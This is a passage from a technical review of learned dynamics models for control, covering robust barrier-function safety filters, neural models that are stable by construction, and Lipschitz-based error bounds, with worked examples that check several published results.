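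The remedy is to vary the input independently of the state while recording, which is called exciting the input. At x = 1, one measurement with u = 0 is enough to rule out the false model, because the real system has velocity 1 and the false model predicts −3. More generally, *Towards Robust Data-Driven Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Actuation Uncertainty* (Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues, 2020) shows that with m inputs, m + 1 data points are enough to bound the possible errors in f̂ and ĝ at every state, provided that the vectors (u, 1) at those points are linearly independent and the Lipschitz constants of the errors are known. For a single input, two different values suffice. Even u = −2x meets this condition, since it applies different inputs at different states. But the bound loosens with distance from the data, so a tight bound at a given state requires recordings of several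 inputs near that state.

They tested this on a simulated pendulum whose motor lost up to 75% of its effect near upright, a loss their approximate model ignored. A filter that treated the model as exact failed to keep the pendulum in the safe set. A robust filter succeeded, and worked almost as well with two recorded input values per state as with six. But it needed a fine grid of recorded states, spaced 1/40 apart in both angle and speed. They also computed the Lipschitz constants from the true equations, which engineers would not have in practice.

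For the racing car, *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* draws inputs at random from the permitted range and holds each one briefly. The learned effect of the input, ∂f̂/∂u, then pointed in almost exactly the right direction, with a median relative error of 8.4%. Random inputs are harmless in simulation, but collecting such data on a real machine may require inputs that cause unsafe behaviour and damage, as Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021) warn in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*.

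### The error in ĝ grows with the input

Excitation reduces the error in ĝ but does not eliminate it, and the filter has to allow for the rest. Suppose that at the current state ‖f − f̂‖ ≤ ε_f and ‖g − ĝ‖ ≤ ε_g. Because the input multiplies the second error, the barrier inequality holds for every system within these bounds exactly when

p + w·u ≥ ‖∇h‖ε_f + ‖∇h‖ε_g‖u‖

The margin on the right-hand side now depends on the input that the filter chooses. The graph of ‖u‖ is a cone, so this is called a second-order cone constraint. The program is still convex and quick to solve, but it can be infeasible even without limits on the input.

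To see when, consider inputs of a given size t. Among these, w·u is largest when u points along w, where it equals t‖w‖. Some input therefore satisfies the constraint exactly when, for some t ≥ 0,

p − ‖∇h‖ε_f + t(‖w‖ − ‖∇h‖ε_g) ≥ 0

If ‖w‖ exceeds ‖∇h‖ε_g, the left side grows with t, so a large enough input satisfies the inequality. Otherwise no t does better than t = 0, which satisfies the inequality only if p ≥ ‖∇h‖ε_f. The program is infeasible exactly when ‖w‖ ≤ ‖∇h‖ε_g and p < ‖∇h‖ε_f. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the set of all systems consistent with their data. There is no input that satisfies the inequality for every system in that set if and only if the set contains a system in which the input has no effect on h and the inequality fails with zero input.

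In the one-dimensional example at x = 1, a perfect model requires u ≤ −1. If the estimate ĝ = 1 may be off by up to 0.5, the filter must enforce u ≤ −2, and if it may be off by up to 0.9, the filter must enforce u ≤ −10. If the error can reach 1, no input is guaranteed to be safe, because the true g might be zero.

Bounding the errors in f̂ and ĝ separately can be too pessimistic. Measurements taken near an input u₀ determine the sum f + gu₀ much better than either part, so the filter may still find a safe input near u₀ even when ĝ is too uncertain. Castañeda and colleagues account for this with a Gaussian process, a regression method that returns a standard deviation with each prediction. They derive exact conditions for the filter's program to be feasible, and a simpler sufficient condition that the filter can check before solving it. The sufficient condition holds if, as the input grows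 in some direction, its predicted effect on h grows faster than the uncertainty.

The test used a simulated cruise controller set to drive at 24 metres per second behind a car travelling at 14. The barrier required a time gap of at least 1.8 seconds. The filter's model had half the car's true mass and rolling resistance, and without learning the car violated the gap after about 7 seconds. Learning ran in episodes that stopped whenever the filter's optimization program became infeasible, which always happened before the car became unsafe. By the seventh episode, with 189 data points, the program stayed feasible throughout and the car kept the required gap. Each step took 7.4 milliseconds on average. The guarantee is probabilistic, with error bounds set at 95%, and it assumes that the barrier chosen for the approximate model is also valid for the real car.

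### A learned ĝ can show influence that does not exist

The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate h before the input appears. For the pendulum, h = 0.16 − θ² marks tilts up to 0.4 radians as safe, and its derivative is −2θω. Torque changes the speed directly but the angle only indirectly, so it first appears in the second derivative. The true w is therefore zero, and a filter that uses the true equations has no valid input at θ = 0.4 and ω = 0.5. The designer can at least tell from this failure that the barrier is unsuitable.

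A network rarely returns an exact zero. Suppose that, in the learned ĝ, torque changes the angle at 0.01 radians per second per newton metre instead of zero. Then w = −0.008, and the closed-form solution applies −50 newton metres, although no torque can change ḣ at that instant. This torque happens to brake the pendulum. If the network's error were −0.01, the filter would apply +50 newton metres and drive the pendulum outwards. In both cases the solver returns a solution without a warning.

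Dividing by ‖w‖² is a problem even when the input's influence on the barrier is weak but nonzero. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* bounds how far errors in the learned models can shift the filtered input, for one constraint and no input limits. The bound has a denominator containing the fourth power of the input's smallest influence on the barrier.

Taylor, Singletary and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that h has the same relative degree for the model and the real system, which follows if both have the same actuation. Engineers can enforce part of this assumption by building known equations into the model. For example, fixing dθ/dt = ω makes the false entry in ĝ exactly zero. They also need a barrier whose first derivative contains the input, here the torque. A high-order barrier function provides one by replacing h with a combination such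 as ḣ + α₁h.

*Neural Barriers* (2026) combines high-order barriers with learned residuals. In ten simulated trials with one obstacle, a robust baseline filter kept h at or above zero. Its lowest value of h was 0.02 with no residual but 8.31 with one type of residual, so in the latter case the filter kept the system much further from the boundary than safety required.

### Limits on the input

If each input must satisfy |uᵢ| ≤ ūᵢ, the largest possible value of w·u is the sum of |wᵢ|ūᵢ. A single barrier constraint p + w·u ≥ 0 is therefore feasible exactly when p plus this sum is at least zero. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact feasibility condition for this case and an algorithm that finds the solution in at most 2m steps for m inputs. Engineers can then tell whether the constraint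 conflicts with the input limits or the solver has failed. With several barriers, the constraints can also conflict with one another. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives exact feasibility conditions, but only for linear systems.

A program that is feasible now may become infeasible later. For example, with ẋ = x + u, the input limited to |u| ≤ 0.8, and the same h = 1 − x², the barrier condition at x = 0.85 requires u ≤ −0.69, which is within the limit. But even with u = −0.8 the state moves outwards at speed 0.05, and beyond about x = 0.90 no permitted input satisfies the condition. Under this input limit, 1 − x² is not a control barrier function, but 0.64 − x² is.

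Wei and Liu tune a barrier's parameters with an evolutionary algorithm until every sampled state near the boundary has a safe input. In 100 simulated collision-avoidance tasks, a barrier based only on distance ran into infeasible states, where no input is safe, every time. A hand-tuned barrier did so 11 times and the optimised one never. All these tests ran on the learned model, and they acknowledge that the resulting inputs may be unsafe on the real system.

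*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* builds the actuator limits into the barrier's training labels. A state counts as safe only if at least one of 22 simulated emergency manoeuvres avoids the obstacle. Among states outside the obstacle, 0.34% fail this test at speeds below 1 metre per second and 4.37% fail at speeds above 4 metres per second. While the car is driving, the filter enforces the actuator limits strictly but lets slack variables relax the barrier constraints. The filter's optimisation problem was feasible at all 74,590 control steps of the races, but the slack variables guarantee feasibility even if the barrier inequality does not hold.

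## Models that are stable or safe by construction

A network fitted to data from a stable system may not be stable. A small error can shift its equilibrium or make simulated trajectories diverge. *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* (Manek and Kolter, 2020) introduced the standard architecture that guarantees stability for every setting of the weights.

### Projecting a network's velocities

Training adjusts two networks at once. The nominal network f̂₀ can have any architecture and returns a velocity for each state. The other network computes V. The model's final velocity f̂ is the one closest to f̂₀ that satisfies

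∇V · f̂ ≤ −αV

for a fixed rate α > 0. At each state, the velocities that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, and the nearest point of a half-space has a simple formula:

f̂ = f̂₀ − ∇V max(0, ∇V · f̂₀ + αV) / ‖∇V‖²

If the nominal velocity already satisfies the inequality, the maximum is zero and the velocity is unchanged. Otherwise the formula subtracts just enough along ∇V to make V fall at exactly the rate αV. The safety filter in the previous section uses the same calculation to change the input that reaches the motors, but this projection changes only the model's prediction.

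### A Lyapunov network with one minimum

At a local minimum of V away from the origin, the gradient is zero while V is positive. The inequality then becomes 0 ≤ −αV, which no velocity satisfies, and the formula divides by zero. *PolarNet* (2026), which proposes a network architecture with a single minimum, gives the example V = x² + sin²(πx). This function is positive everywhere except at the origin, but it has another local minimum near x = 0.90. V decreases as x increases from about 0.56 to 0.90, so a model that lowers V has to move away from the origin there.

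Manek and Kolter rule out such dips by making V convex. They use an input-convex neural network, whose layers are

z₁ = σ(W₀x + b₀)

zᵢ₊₁ = σ(Uᵢzᵢ + Wᵢx + bᵢ)

where no entry of any Uᵢ is negative and the activation σ is convex and never decreases. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and applying σ keeps it convex, so the final output g(x) is a convex function of x. They then set

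V(x) = σ(g(x) − g(0)) + κ‖x‖²

with a small κ > 0. Here σ is a ReLU with a rounded corner, so V has a gradient everywhere. V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. A convex function lies above its tangents, which gives ∇V(x) · x ≥ V(x), so the gradient cannot be zero at any other state.

Because convexity is stricter than necessary, the paper also allows g(x) to be replaced with g(F(x)), where F is an invertible network. It doesn't treat this version carefully enough. The term κ‖x‖² still depends on x directly, so if F distorts space strongly, the gradients of the two terms can cancel at some state away from the origin. Using κ‖F(x) − F(0)‖² instead would prevent this, provided the derivative of F is also invertible.

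### The stability proof and its tests

The proof is short. V lies between κ‖x‖² and M‖x‖² for some number M. The lower bound is the quadratic term itself. The upper bound holds because σ is quadratic near zero and g grows at most linearly. Integrating the decrease condition gives V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0))e^(−αt), and combining this with the two bounds gives

‖x(t)‖ ≤ √(M/κ) ‖x(0)‖ e^(−αt/2)

Every trajectory of the model therefore converges exponentially to the origin from any starting state.

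The stability guarantee also requires that the model's trajectories exist. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, point out that ∇V/‖∇V‖² grows without limit near the equilibrium, so a projection that uses it may not be Lipschitz there. For example, if V = x², α = 1 and the nominal velocity is 1 near the origin, the model's velocity is 1 just to the left of the origin and −x/2 just to the right. A nominal network that returns zero at the origin avoids this jump.

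Manek and Kolter tested their stable model on simulated damped pendulums with up to eight links in a chain. For eight links, its error and that of an unconstrained network both grew at first, but later the stable model's error shrank while the unconstrained network's kept growing. The decrease is partly automatic, because the simulated pendulum and the stable model come to rest in the same place. The pendulum is still slightly outside the class of systems the model can represent, because the model can have only one equilibrium. A chain of eight links has 256, since each link can hang down or stand upright.

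They also generated video textures, which are synthetic videos that continue the motion in a sample clip. One network compressed each frame into 320 numbers, the stable model advanced these numbers in time, and another network turned them back into frames. With an unconstrained model, the numbers soon diverged and the picture froze. The stable model kept producing realistic frames over long runs, although the theorem implies that these videos must also eventually stop moving.

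### Adding a controller

For a system with an input, the plain projection would force V to fall under every input, which few systems allow. Min, Richards and Azizan (2023), in *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability*, require it only for the input that a learned controller π(x) applies. Their method, CoILS, computes the correction at that input and then applies it to the model's velocity for all inputs:

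f̂(x, u) = f̂₀(x, u) − ∇V max(0, ∇V · f̂₀(x, π(x)) + αV) / ‖∇V‖²

The training loss is the prediction error plus an optional penalty on large weights. Samples whose input is close to the controller's count up to twice as much. No term directly rewards stabilising the system, but training can still improve the controller. The model fits best when the projection has little to correct, which happens when π already makes V decrease under the dynamics in the data.

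Min and colleagues drop the convexity requirement to keep V flexible. Their theorem that the model is stable for any weights therefore assumes that V has no flat point away from the origin, which the architecture no longer guarantees. Most of their randomly initialised networks met this condition. Min and colleagues also stop the denominator from falling below 0.001, which makes the correction weaker than the proof requires wherever ‖∇V‖ is below about 0.03, including at states very close to the origin.

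Min and colleagues tested CoILS on three simulated systems with two state variables each, using 100,000 random samples of states and inputs. One was a Van der Pol oscillator, which without control spirals away from the origin into a steady oscillation (they call the origin stable, but their equation makes it unstable). The others were an inverted pendulum and a bicycle following a circular path. The learned controllers brought the true systems to the origin in all three tests. The true pendulum moved differently over time from its model, which was inaccurate near zero angular speed. They suggest using the known equation dθ/dt = ω. Building this equation into only the nominal network would not be enough, because the projection shifts velocities along ∇V and can change dθ/dt.

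For the true system they prove a weaker result. Let r be the greatest distance from any pair (x, π(x)) to the nearest sample, and let e be the largest prediction error at a sample. If the true dynamics and the model have Lipschitz constants K and K̂, the model's error is at most (K + K̂)r + e. The true system then reaches a ball of radius R around the origin if

(K + K̂)r + e < ακR²/G

where G is the steepest slope of V outside the ball. This is the margin argument from earlier in a new form. The proof also needs the state to stay in the sampled region on the way, which holds if it starts in a level set that fits inside.

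The condition is hard to satisfy. The pendulum's equations imply that K is at least 33, and a typical point lies about 0.1 from the nearest of the 100,000 samples. Suppose that the fit is perfect at the samples, that K̂ equals K, and that V is no steeper than its quadratic term, whose slope is 5.7 at the corners of the region. Even with the larger of the paper's two values of α, the smallest ball that satisfies the condition has a radius of about 3.9, while the whole region extends only 4 in each direction. The theorem therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence from simulation that the controller works.

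### Other properties that an architecture can impose

*Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) extends the projection from a single equilibrium to sets such as limit cycles, which are closed loops that nearby trajectories approach. An invertible network maps the state to new coordinates in which the loop is a circle. One correction makes trajectories approach the circle, and another keeps them on it. The modeller has to know in advance that the system has a limit cycle, but the network learns its shape. On a Van der Pol oscillator, the model predicted long trajectories much better than a version without the constraint.

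In a contracting system, any two trajectories converge exponentially, so the system forgets its starting state. Jaffe, Davydov and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Neural Contracting Dynamics*, write the model as f̂ = A(x)(x − x*), where x* is the equilibrium and A is an antisymmetric matrix minus a positive semidefinite one minus αI. The antisymmetric part only rotates the state around x*, and the rest pulls it inwards, so the distance to x* shrinks at a rate of at least α. This excludes some stable systems, even linear ones. An example is

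dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 4x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂

Starting from (1, 1), this system moves away from the origin before returning. Rescaling x₂ by a factor of 4 removes this initial movement away. In general, an invertible network learns the change of coordinates along with the dynamics. This approach had an average trajectory error of 0.44 on simulated eight-link pendulums, compared with 1.86 for Manek and Kolter's model.

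*On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) imposes a barrier condition instead. At each simulation step, a quadratic program changes some of the network's weights as little as possible so that ∇h · f̂ ≥ −αh. This condition is linear in the weights of the last layer, and the paper also gives a version for deeper layers. The method was tested on models of two simulated walking robots, using 34 limits to keep the state within the range of the data. The constrained model stayed within the limits, which the unconstrained model broke, and had about the same prediction error. But keeping a model's predictions within limits is not evidence that the real robot will stay within them. The method directly affects safety when the network's output is a control input, as in the paper's tests on a simulated car with noisy lidar. *FI-ODE* (2022) trains a network towards forward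 invariance and then verifies the condition everywhere on the boundary of the set.

Port-Hamiltonian models need no projection. They have the form f̂ = (J − R)∇H, where H is a learned energy, J is antisymmetric and R is positive semidefinite. The energy never increases, because its rate of change is −∇H · R∇H. Roth and colleagues (2025) make H convex, which gives a single stable equilibrium. In *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks for Systems with Multiple Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, Heilig, Püttschneider and colleagues (2026) instead make H a product of factors, each of which is zero at one chosen equilibrium. Other equilibria must then exist between the chosen ones. If all of these others are unstable and friction acts in every direction, almost every trajectory converges to one of the chosen equilibria.

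Harting and colleagues address systems that recover only from a limited region. Their projection makes V fall where V < 1, stay constant where V = 1 and rise where V > 1, so the set V < 1 is exactly the model's region of attraction, though not necessarily the system's own. On a simulated power system with two generators, 96.7% of the tested states inside this set converged. A sum-of-squares method found a region in which every tested state converged, but the region was much smaller and the method needed the system's equations.

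A different approach imposes the Lyapunov conditions as constraints when fitting the model. *Learning interpretable and stable dynamical models via mixed-integer Lyapunov-constrained optimization* (2026) does this for models built from a library of simple functions, so people can read the fitted models as equations.

### A perfect certificate for an unstable system

Manek and Kolter also plotted their model with random weights in both networks. This untrained model was stable, as the theorem guarantees, so its stability is not evidence about any real system.

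Suppose the true system is ẋ = 0.5x, which moves away from the origin, and the nominal network has learned this perfectly. Let V = x² and α = 1. Then ∇V · f̂₀ = x², and adding αV gives 2x². Dividing by ‖∇V‖² = 4x² and multiplying by ∇V = 2x gives a correction of x, so the model is

f̂ = 0.5x − x = −0.5x

The model satisfies its certificate exactly, with ∇V · f̂ = −x² = −αV at every state, but its velocity has the wrong sign. Starting from 0.1, it predicts a state of 0.0007 after 10 seconds, while the true system is at 14.8. A different V could reduce the velocity error, but never below 0.5|x|, because every stable model has to move towards the origin.

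The same can happen with CoILS when the motor is too weak. In the previous section's example, ẋ = x + u with |u| ≤ 0.8, full braking (u = −0.8) at x = 1 still leaves an outward velocity of 0.2. With V = x² and α = 1, the projection changes this velocity to −0.5, so the controller appears to work in the model.

Exponentially growing data clearly don't suit a stable model, but other mismatches are harder to notice. In Manek and Kolter's class, one equilibrium attracts every state. The class therefore excludes limit cycles, such as the regular shedding of vortices behind a cylinder in a current, and systems with several stable equilibria, such as a buckled beam that can rest bent to either side. It also excludes every system that recovers only from a limited region, such as the pendulum with capped torque in the first section, so a model from this class would wrongly predict that the pendulum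 recovers from any angle.

### How to detect the distortion

Harting and colleagues bound the model's error by two terms:

‖f − f̂‖ ≤ ‖f − f̂₀‖ + max(0, ∇V · f̂₀ + αV) / ‖∇V‖

The last term is the size of the correction, which is |x| in the example. Engineers can compute it at any state without knowing f, but it is hard to interpret on its own because training acts on the network only through the projection. Where the projection is active, it discards the component of f̂₀ along ∇V. Nominal velocities of 0.5x and 3x both become −0.5x, so they fit the data equally well.

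A clearer test is to fit an unconstrained network to the same data and compare the errors. Heilig and colleagues did this for the Duffing oscillator, a standard model of a system with two stable rest positions. On test data, the average velocity error was 0.004 for the unconstrained network and 0.088 for the model with one equilibrium. That model's training error was about the same, at 0.085. Overfitting would have produced a low training error, so the cause is the model class, and more data would not help.

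Harting and colleagues fitted Manek and Kolter's model to a Van der Pol oscillator running backwards in time, which converges to the origin only from inside a closed curve. The model's errors were high in places where a lack of data did not explain them, and its trajectories crossed the curve. The true system moves along the boundary of a region of attraction when it starts there, so if the boundary is a level set of V, V does not decrease. A model that has to lower V must add an inward velocity of about αV/‖∇V‖, which is small only if V is very steep.

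A globally stable model can fit well on average and still distort the dynamics. On the power system, Manek and Kolter's model had about half the mean trajectory error of the model by Harting and colleagues. The stability constraint reduced accuracy only slightly because a small change to the equations makes that system globally stable. But the true equations have an unstable equilibrium at a generator angle of about 1.05 radians from the operating point, and a system that starts at rest just beyond it moves away. The globally stable model returns the same state to the origin.

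Engineers can also bypass the model by computing ∇V · ẋ from measured velocities. In the unstable example this gives x², which is positive at every sample, so the certificate is invalid. Negative values at every sample would not prove it valid. *Learning Geometrically-Informed Lyapunov Functions with Deep Diffeomorphic RBF Networks* (2025) fits a Lyapunov function to recorded trajectories instead of imposing it on a model. For a system with two stable equilibria, the fitted function had its minima at those equilibria.

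### When stability is known beforehand

Engineers often know that a system is stable. A pendulum with friction eventually comes to rest, for example, so a model that predicts otherwise is wrong even if it fits the data. In such cases, a stability constraint rules out only wrong models, which can make up for missing data. On the Duffing oscillator, the model constrained to have two stable equilibria had a test error of 0.0009, less than a quarter of the unconstrained network's, and matched that network's final fit in about one eighth of the training steps. The comparison somewhat favours the constrained model, because Heilig and colleagues initialised its equilibria near their true positions. On a harder system, a pendulum above four magnets, the correct constraint raised the test error from 0.015 to 0.025.

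Built-in stability helps long predictions most. Takeishi and Kawahara simulated the flow behind a cylinder and trained models only on the early phase, before regular vortex shedding began. They then used each model to predict how a flow already close to the regular oscillation would continue. The unconstrained model and the model with a stable equilibrium both failed to reproduce the oscillation. The model with a built-in limit cycle kept oscillating plausibly, with a slight timing error. Its guarantee applies to the 26 numbers that summarise the flow, not to the 89,351 measurements behind them.

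In robot programming, stability can be a design goal. *Scalable and Efficient Continual Learning from Demonstration* (Auddy, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of Manek and Kolter's model to teach a robot arm motions that a person has demonstrated. The model generates the motion that the arm should follow, so a proof that this motion reaches its goal is directly useful, although how well the arm follows it remains uncertain.

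Even if an existing machine is known to be stable, the V learned with its model may not certify it. The linear system from Jaffe and colleagues is stable, but V = ‖x‖² rises along it at (1, 1), so the level sets of that V are not forward-invariant. The construction provides a margin, αV, which must exceed ‖∇V‖ times the error of the final model f̂. In the example of the unstable system, the nominal network has no error, so a bound on its error would not reveal the problem. The final model's error is |x|, so the condition becomes x² > 2x², which correctly fails at every state.

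## Bounding the model's error over a whole region

Every margin so far depends on ε, the bound on the residual f − f̂. Engineers can compute the residual at any state and input where they have measured the real system. To bound it over a whole region, they also need an assumption about how f behaves between measurements.

### Why a low test error is not a bound

Training minimises the average squared error, and engineers usually judge the finished model by the same average on held-out data. This average can be low even when the error is large in a small part of the region. If a model's error is 1 on a thousandth of the region and zero elsewhere, its mean squared error is only 0.001, and a test on 1,000 random points has a 37% chance of missing that part. Trajectories of the real system can still pass through it, and V may rise there.

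*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to predict 50 successive states of a simulated system. The network's mean squared error on validation data was 0.002. A verifier then searched the whole domain for errors above 0.1, certifying 99.03% of it and finding 29 counterexamples in the rest.

That search was possible because the equations for the dynamics f were known. The program divides the domain into boxes, approximates f in each box with a linear function and a bound on the approximation error, and checks the network against both. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the box. This took 95 seconds for a spacecraft model with seven state variables. The program could work without the equations if it had linear upper and lower bounds on f, but measurements alone do not provide those either.

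Mathiesen and colleagues also compared two learned models. A network with 4.2 million parameters had learned the chaotic Lorenz system from its trajectories, and a network with 67,000 parameters imitated the larger one. After 89 hours the program had certified that their outputs differ by at most 0.6 on the domain. This calculation does not bound the larger network's error relative to the Lorenz system, which an engineer would have to add to bound the smaller network's error.

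Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, calculate how many samples any training algorithm would need to guarantee a given accuracy at every input. They assume only that the unknown function is a ReLU network of a given architecture, and conclude that the task is intractable. A practical bound therefore requires stronger assumptions about f.

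### The covering bound

The usual assumption is that f is Lipschitz continuous, with a known constant K. The error bound that Min and colleagues used for CoILS follows from it. Write z for a state and input together, and let zᵢ be the nearest sample to z. Then

f(z) − f̂(z) = [f(z) − f(zᵢ)] + [f(zᵢ) − f̂(zᵢ)] + [f̂(zᵢ) − f̂(z)]

The first bracket is at most K times the distance from z to the sample, and the last is at most K̂ times that distance, where K̂ is the model's Lipschitz constant. The middle bracket is the model's error at the sample, which is at most e, the largest error at any sample. If r is now the covering radius of the whole region (the greatest distance from any of its points to the nearest sample), then everywhere in the region

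‖f(z) − f̂(z)‖ ≤ Kr + e + K̂r

A held-out test set works just as well as the training data, provided that engineers use the model's largest error on it instead of the average and make sure that its samples leave no large gaps in the region.

No smaller bound follows from the Lipschitz constants, the sample spacing and the errors at the samples alone. Suppose that K = K̂ = 1, that two samples on a line are 0.2 apart, and that the model is exact at both. Between them, f can rise at slope 1 to the midpoint and fall back at slope −1 while f̂ does the opposite. At the midpoint, r = 0.1 and the two functions differ by 0.2, which equals (K + K̂)r.

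The argument also bounds the model's error at each point separately, based on the distance to the nearest sample. Engineers can therefore sample sparsely where V decreases quickly and densely where it decreases slowly. A later section describes a method that does this and needs far fewer points.

### A certificate from two networks

Zhou and colleagues built a complete method on the covering bound. One network, with a single hidden layer of 100 to 200 tanh units, learns the dynamics from states and inputs drawn uniformly from the region. A second network, with six hidden units, represents V. They train the controller, u = C tanh(kx + b), together with V, and C keeps the input within the motor's limits.

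As in the work of Chang and colleagues, a solver (here dReal) searches for violations outside the excluded ball and returns them as training data. With the covering bound as ε, the margin condition β > Lε becomes

β > L(Kr + e + K̂r)

Because L, the bound on the gradient of V, changes during training, the program recomputes β in every round.

The theory assumes that engineers know K as well as the linearisation at the equilibrium. It also requires exact measurements of ẋ, spread densely over all states and inputs in the region. This was easy in the experiments because the data came from the equations. Zhou and colleagues list noisy measurements, limited access to the state and scarce data as problems for future work.

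The experiments covered three systems. The first was a Van der Pol oscillator with a stable origin, two state variables and no input. Its certified region was comparable to the one the same approach found with the true equations, and larger than the one from a standard linear method. The second was a unicycle following a circle, with its distance and angle errors as the state. The third was an inverted pendulum, for which the network learned only the acceleration. The certified regions for the unicycle and the pendulum were also larger than those from the linear method.

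For the unicycle and the pendulum, the published figures allow a check of the margin:

| | Unicycle | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| K, true dynamics | 45 | 33.214 |
| K̂, learned model | 108 | 633.806 |
| r, covering radius | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| e, largest error at a sample | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Covering bound, Kr + e + K̂r | 0.0223 | 0.0384 |
| L, gradient bound | 4.43 | 0.51 |
| β, margin | 0.1 | 0.02 |
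| Largest permitted error, β/L | 0.0226 | 0.0392 |

Both covering bounds are below the permitted error, though only just. The result therefore depends on whether r, K̂ and K are right.

### How many samples the published radii require

The samples cover the region only if balls of radius r around them fill it, so the number of samples must be at least the region's volume divided by the volume of one ball. The pendulum's region is a disc of radius 4 in the two state variables, combined with inputs from −20 to 20, which gives a volume of about 2,011. A ball of radius 0.00005 has a volume of about 5.2 × 10⁻¹³, so covering the region takes at least 4 × 10¹⁵ samples. Collecting them at a thousand measurements per second would take about 120,000 years. For the unicycle, with a disc of radius 0.8 and inputs from −5 to 5, the minimum is 5 × 10¹² samples.

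The certificate concerns only the inputs that the controller applies, so samples close to the pairs (x, π(x)) would be enough. These pairs form a two-dimensional surface. Covering it takes at least 6 × 10⁹ samples for the pendulum, or 74 days at the same rate, and at least 6 × 10⁷ for the unicycle, or 18 hours. But engineers can collect such data only once the controller is final, and Zhou and colleagues instead describe a large test set drawn uniformly over states and inputs.

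These counts are calculated from the published radii and domains. The paper gives only one sample count, 9 million for the oscillator. With 9 million samples of the pendulum, r would be at least 0.038, and the covering bound would be about 25, more than 600 times the permitted error. A covering radius of 0.00005 seems implausible for any data set used in the paper.

For the oscillator, 9 million samples is realistic. They cover a square with sides of length 3, where a regular grid of that many points would have a covering radius of 0.0007. Random points leave larger gaps, up to roughly 0.002. The steepest slope of the true equations on the square is about 5.6, so Kr lies between 0.004 and 0.013, similar to the largest sample error of 0.0085. The result differs from the pendulum's largely because the pendulum has one more input dimension. Halving r takes 4 times as many samples in two dimensions,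 8 times as many in three, and 4,096 times as many in twelve.

The certificates may still be correct. Zhou and colleagues report that all three Lyapunov functions are valid when tested on the true equations. But the method is supposed to work without those equations. In a later thesis, *Learning-Based Stability Certification and System Identification of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025), Zhou learns the dynamics through the Koopman generator, a linear operator that describes how functions of the state change over time. Zhou writes that Koopman methods need significantly less data than most classical methods.

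### The slope of the learned model

Most of the pendulum's covering bound comes from the network, with K̂r contributing 0.0317 of the total 0.0384 and Kr only 0.0017. The network's Lipschitz constant K̂ is 19 times the pendulum's constant K. It could be much smaller, since Zhou and colleagues prove that some network fits f to any accuracy with a Lipschitz constant barely above that of f. If K̂ were equal to K, the covering radius could be ten times larger and the number of samples about a thousand times smaller.

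Engineers have the network's weights, so bounding K̂ takes computation but no data. The simplest method multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector. The product is a valid upper bound but usually far too large, because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced a tighter method called LipSDP. The slope of a tanh or ReLU unit always lies between 0 and 1, which gives one quadratic inequality per unit. LipSDP uses a convex program to find the smallest Lipschitz bound that follows from a weighted sum of these inequalities. It takes about 5 seconds for a network with one layer of 500 units and about 12 minutes for one with 3,000 units.

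Zhou and colleagues used the version of LipSDP that gives the tightest bounds, which adds inequalities for pairs of units, but this version is wrong. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with two tanh units, whose output resembles a cosine and has a steepest slope of about 1. The method accepts any positive number, however small, as an upper bound on this slope. The added inequality implies that if the inputs of two units change by the same amount, so do their outputs. This is false when the units have different biases, because one may be on the steep part of the tanh curve and the other on the flat part.

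The version with one inequality per unit is sound. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) adopts the same restriction to avoid the counterexample. The sound version has fewer variables to optimise, so its bound is never smaller than that of the faulty version. For the unicycle and the pendulum, a K̂ only 3% larger would break both inequalities if the other figures were unchanged. The true constants may well be below the published ones, but the published calculation does not prove it.

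For larger models, the available bounds are either loose or slow to compute. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that LipSDP has severe difficulty with deep and wide networks, and that even its faster variants scale much worse than the product of layer norms. Pauli and colleagues instead control K̂ during training by enforcing a chosen limit at every step, which reduces accuracy somewhat if the limit is tight.

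### The slope of the real system

K is a property of the unknown system, so it can't be computed from a network's weights. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues derived it from the system's equations. For the pendulum, their value of 33.214 is exactly the maximum norm of the gradient of the acceleration formula that the network was supposed to learn.

Rough physical knowledge is sometimes enough to bound K. Suppose engineers know the form of the pendulum's equation and its friction coefficient, but only that its mass is at least 0.1 kg and its rod at least 0.4 m long (the true values are 0.15 kg and 0.5 m). The formula gives K ≤ 67.4. This doubles K, but r would have to shrink by only about 5% from its largest permitted value, because K̂ is much larger than K. But engineers who know the form of the equation can fit its coefficients directly and may not need a neural model.

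Without such knowledge, engineers can estimate K from data as the steepest slope between any two samples. If the measurements are exact, this estimate is never too high, but it is usually too low. Suppose f is flat except for one ramp, where it rises by 1 over a distance of 0.01, so the true constant is 100. With samples 0.1 apart, the steepest slope in the data may be only 10, and the covering bound would then be invalid where f changes fastest.

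The statistical literature confirms that this is a general problem. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) proves that an estimator returning the smallest Lipschitz constant consistent with the data converges to the true constant, but only as the amount of data grows without limit. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that unless every possible input has been sampled, data can give a lower confidence bound on the constant but not an upper one.

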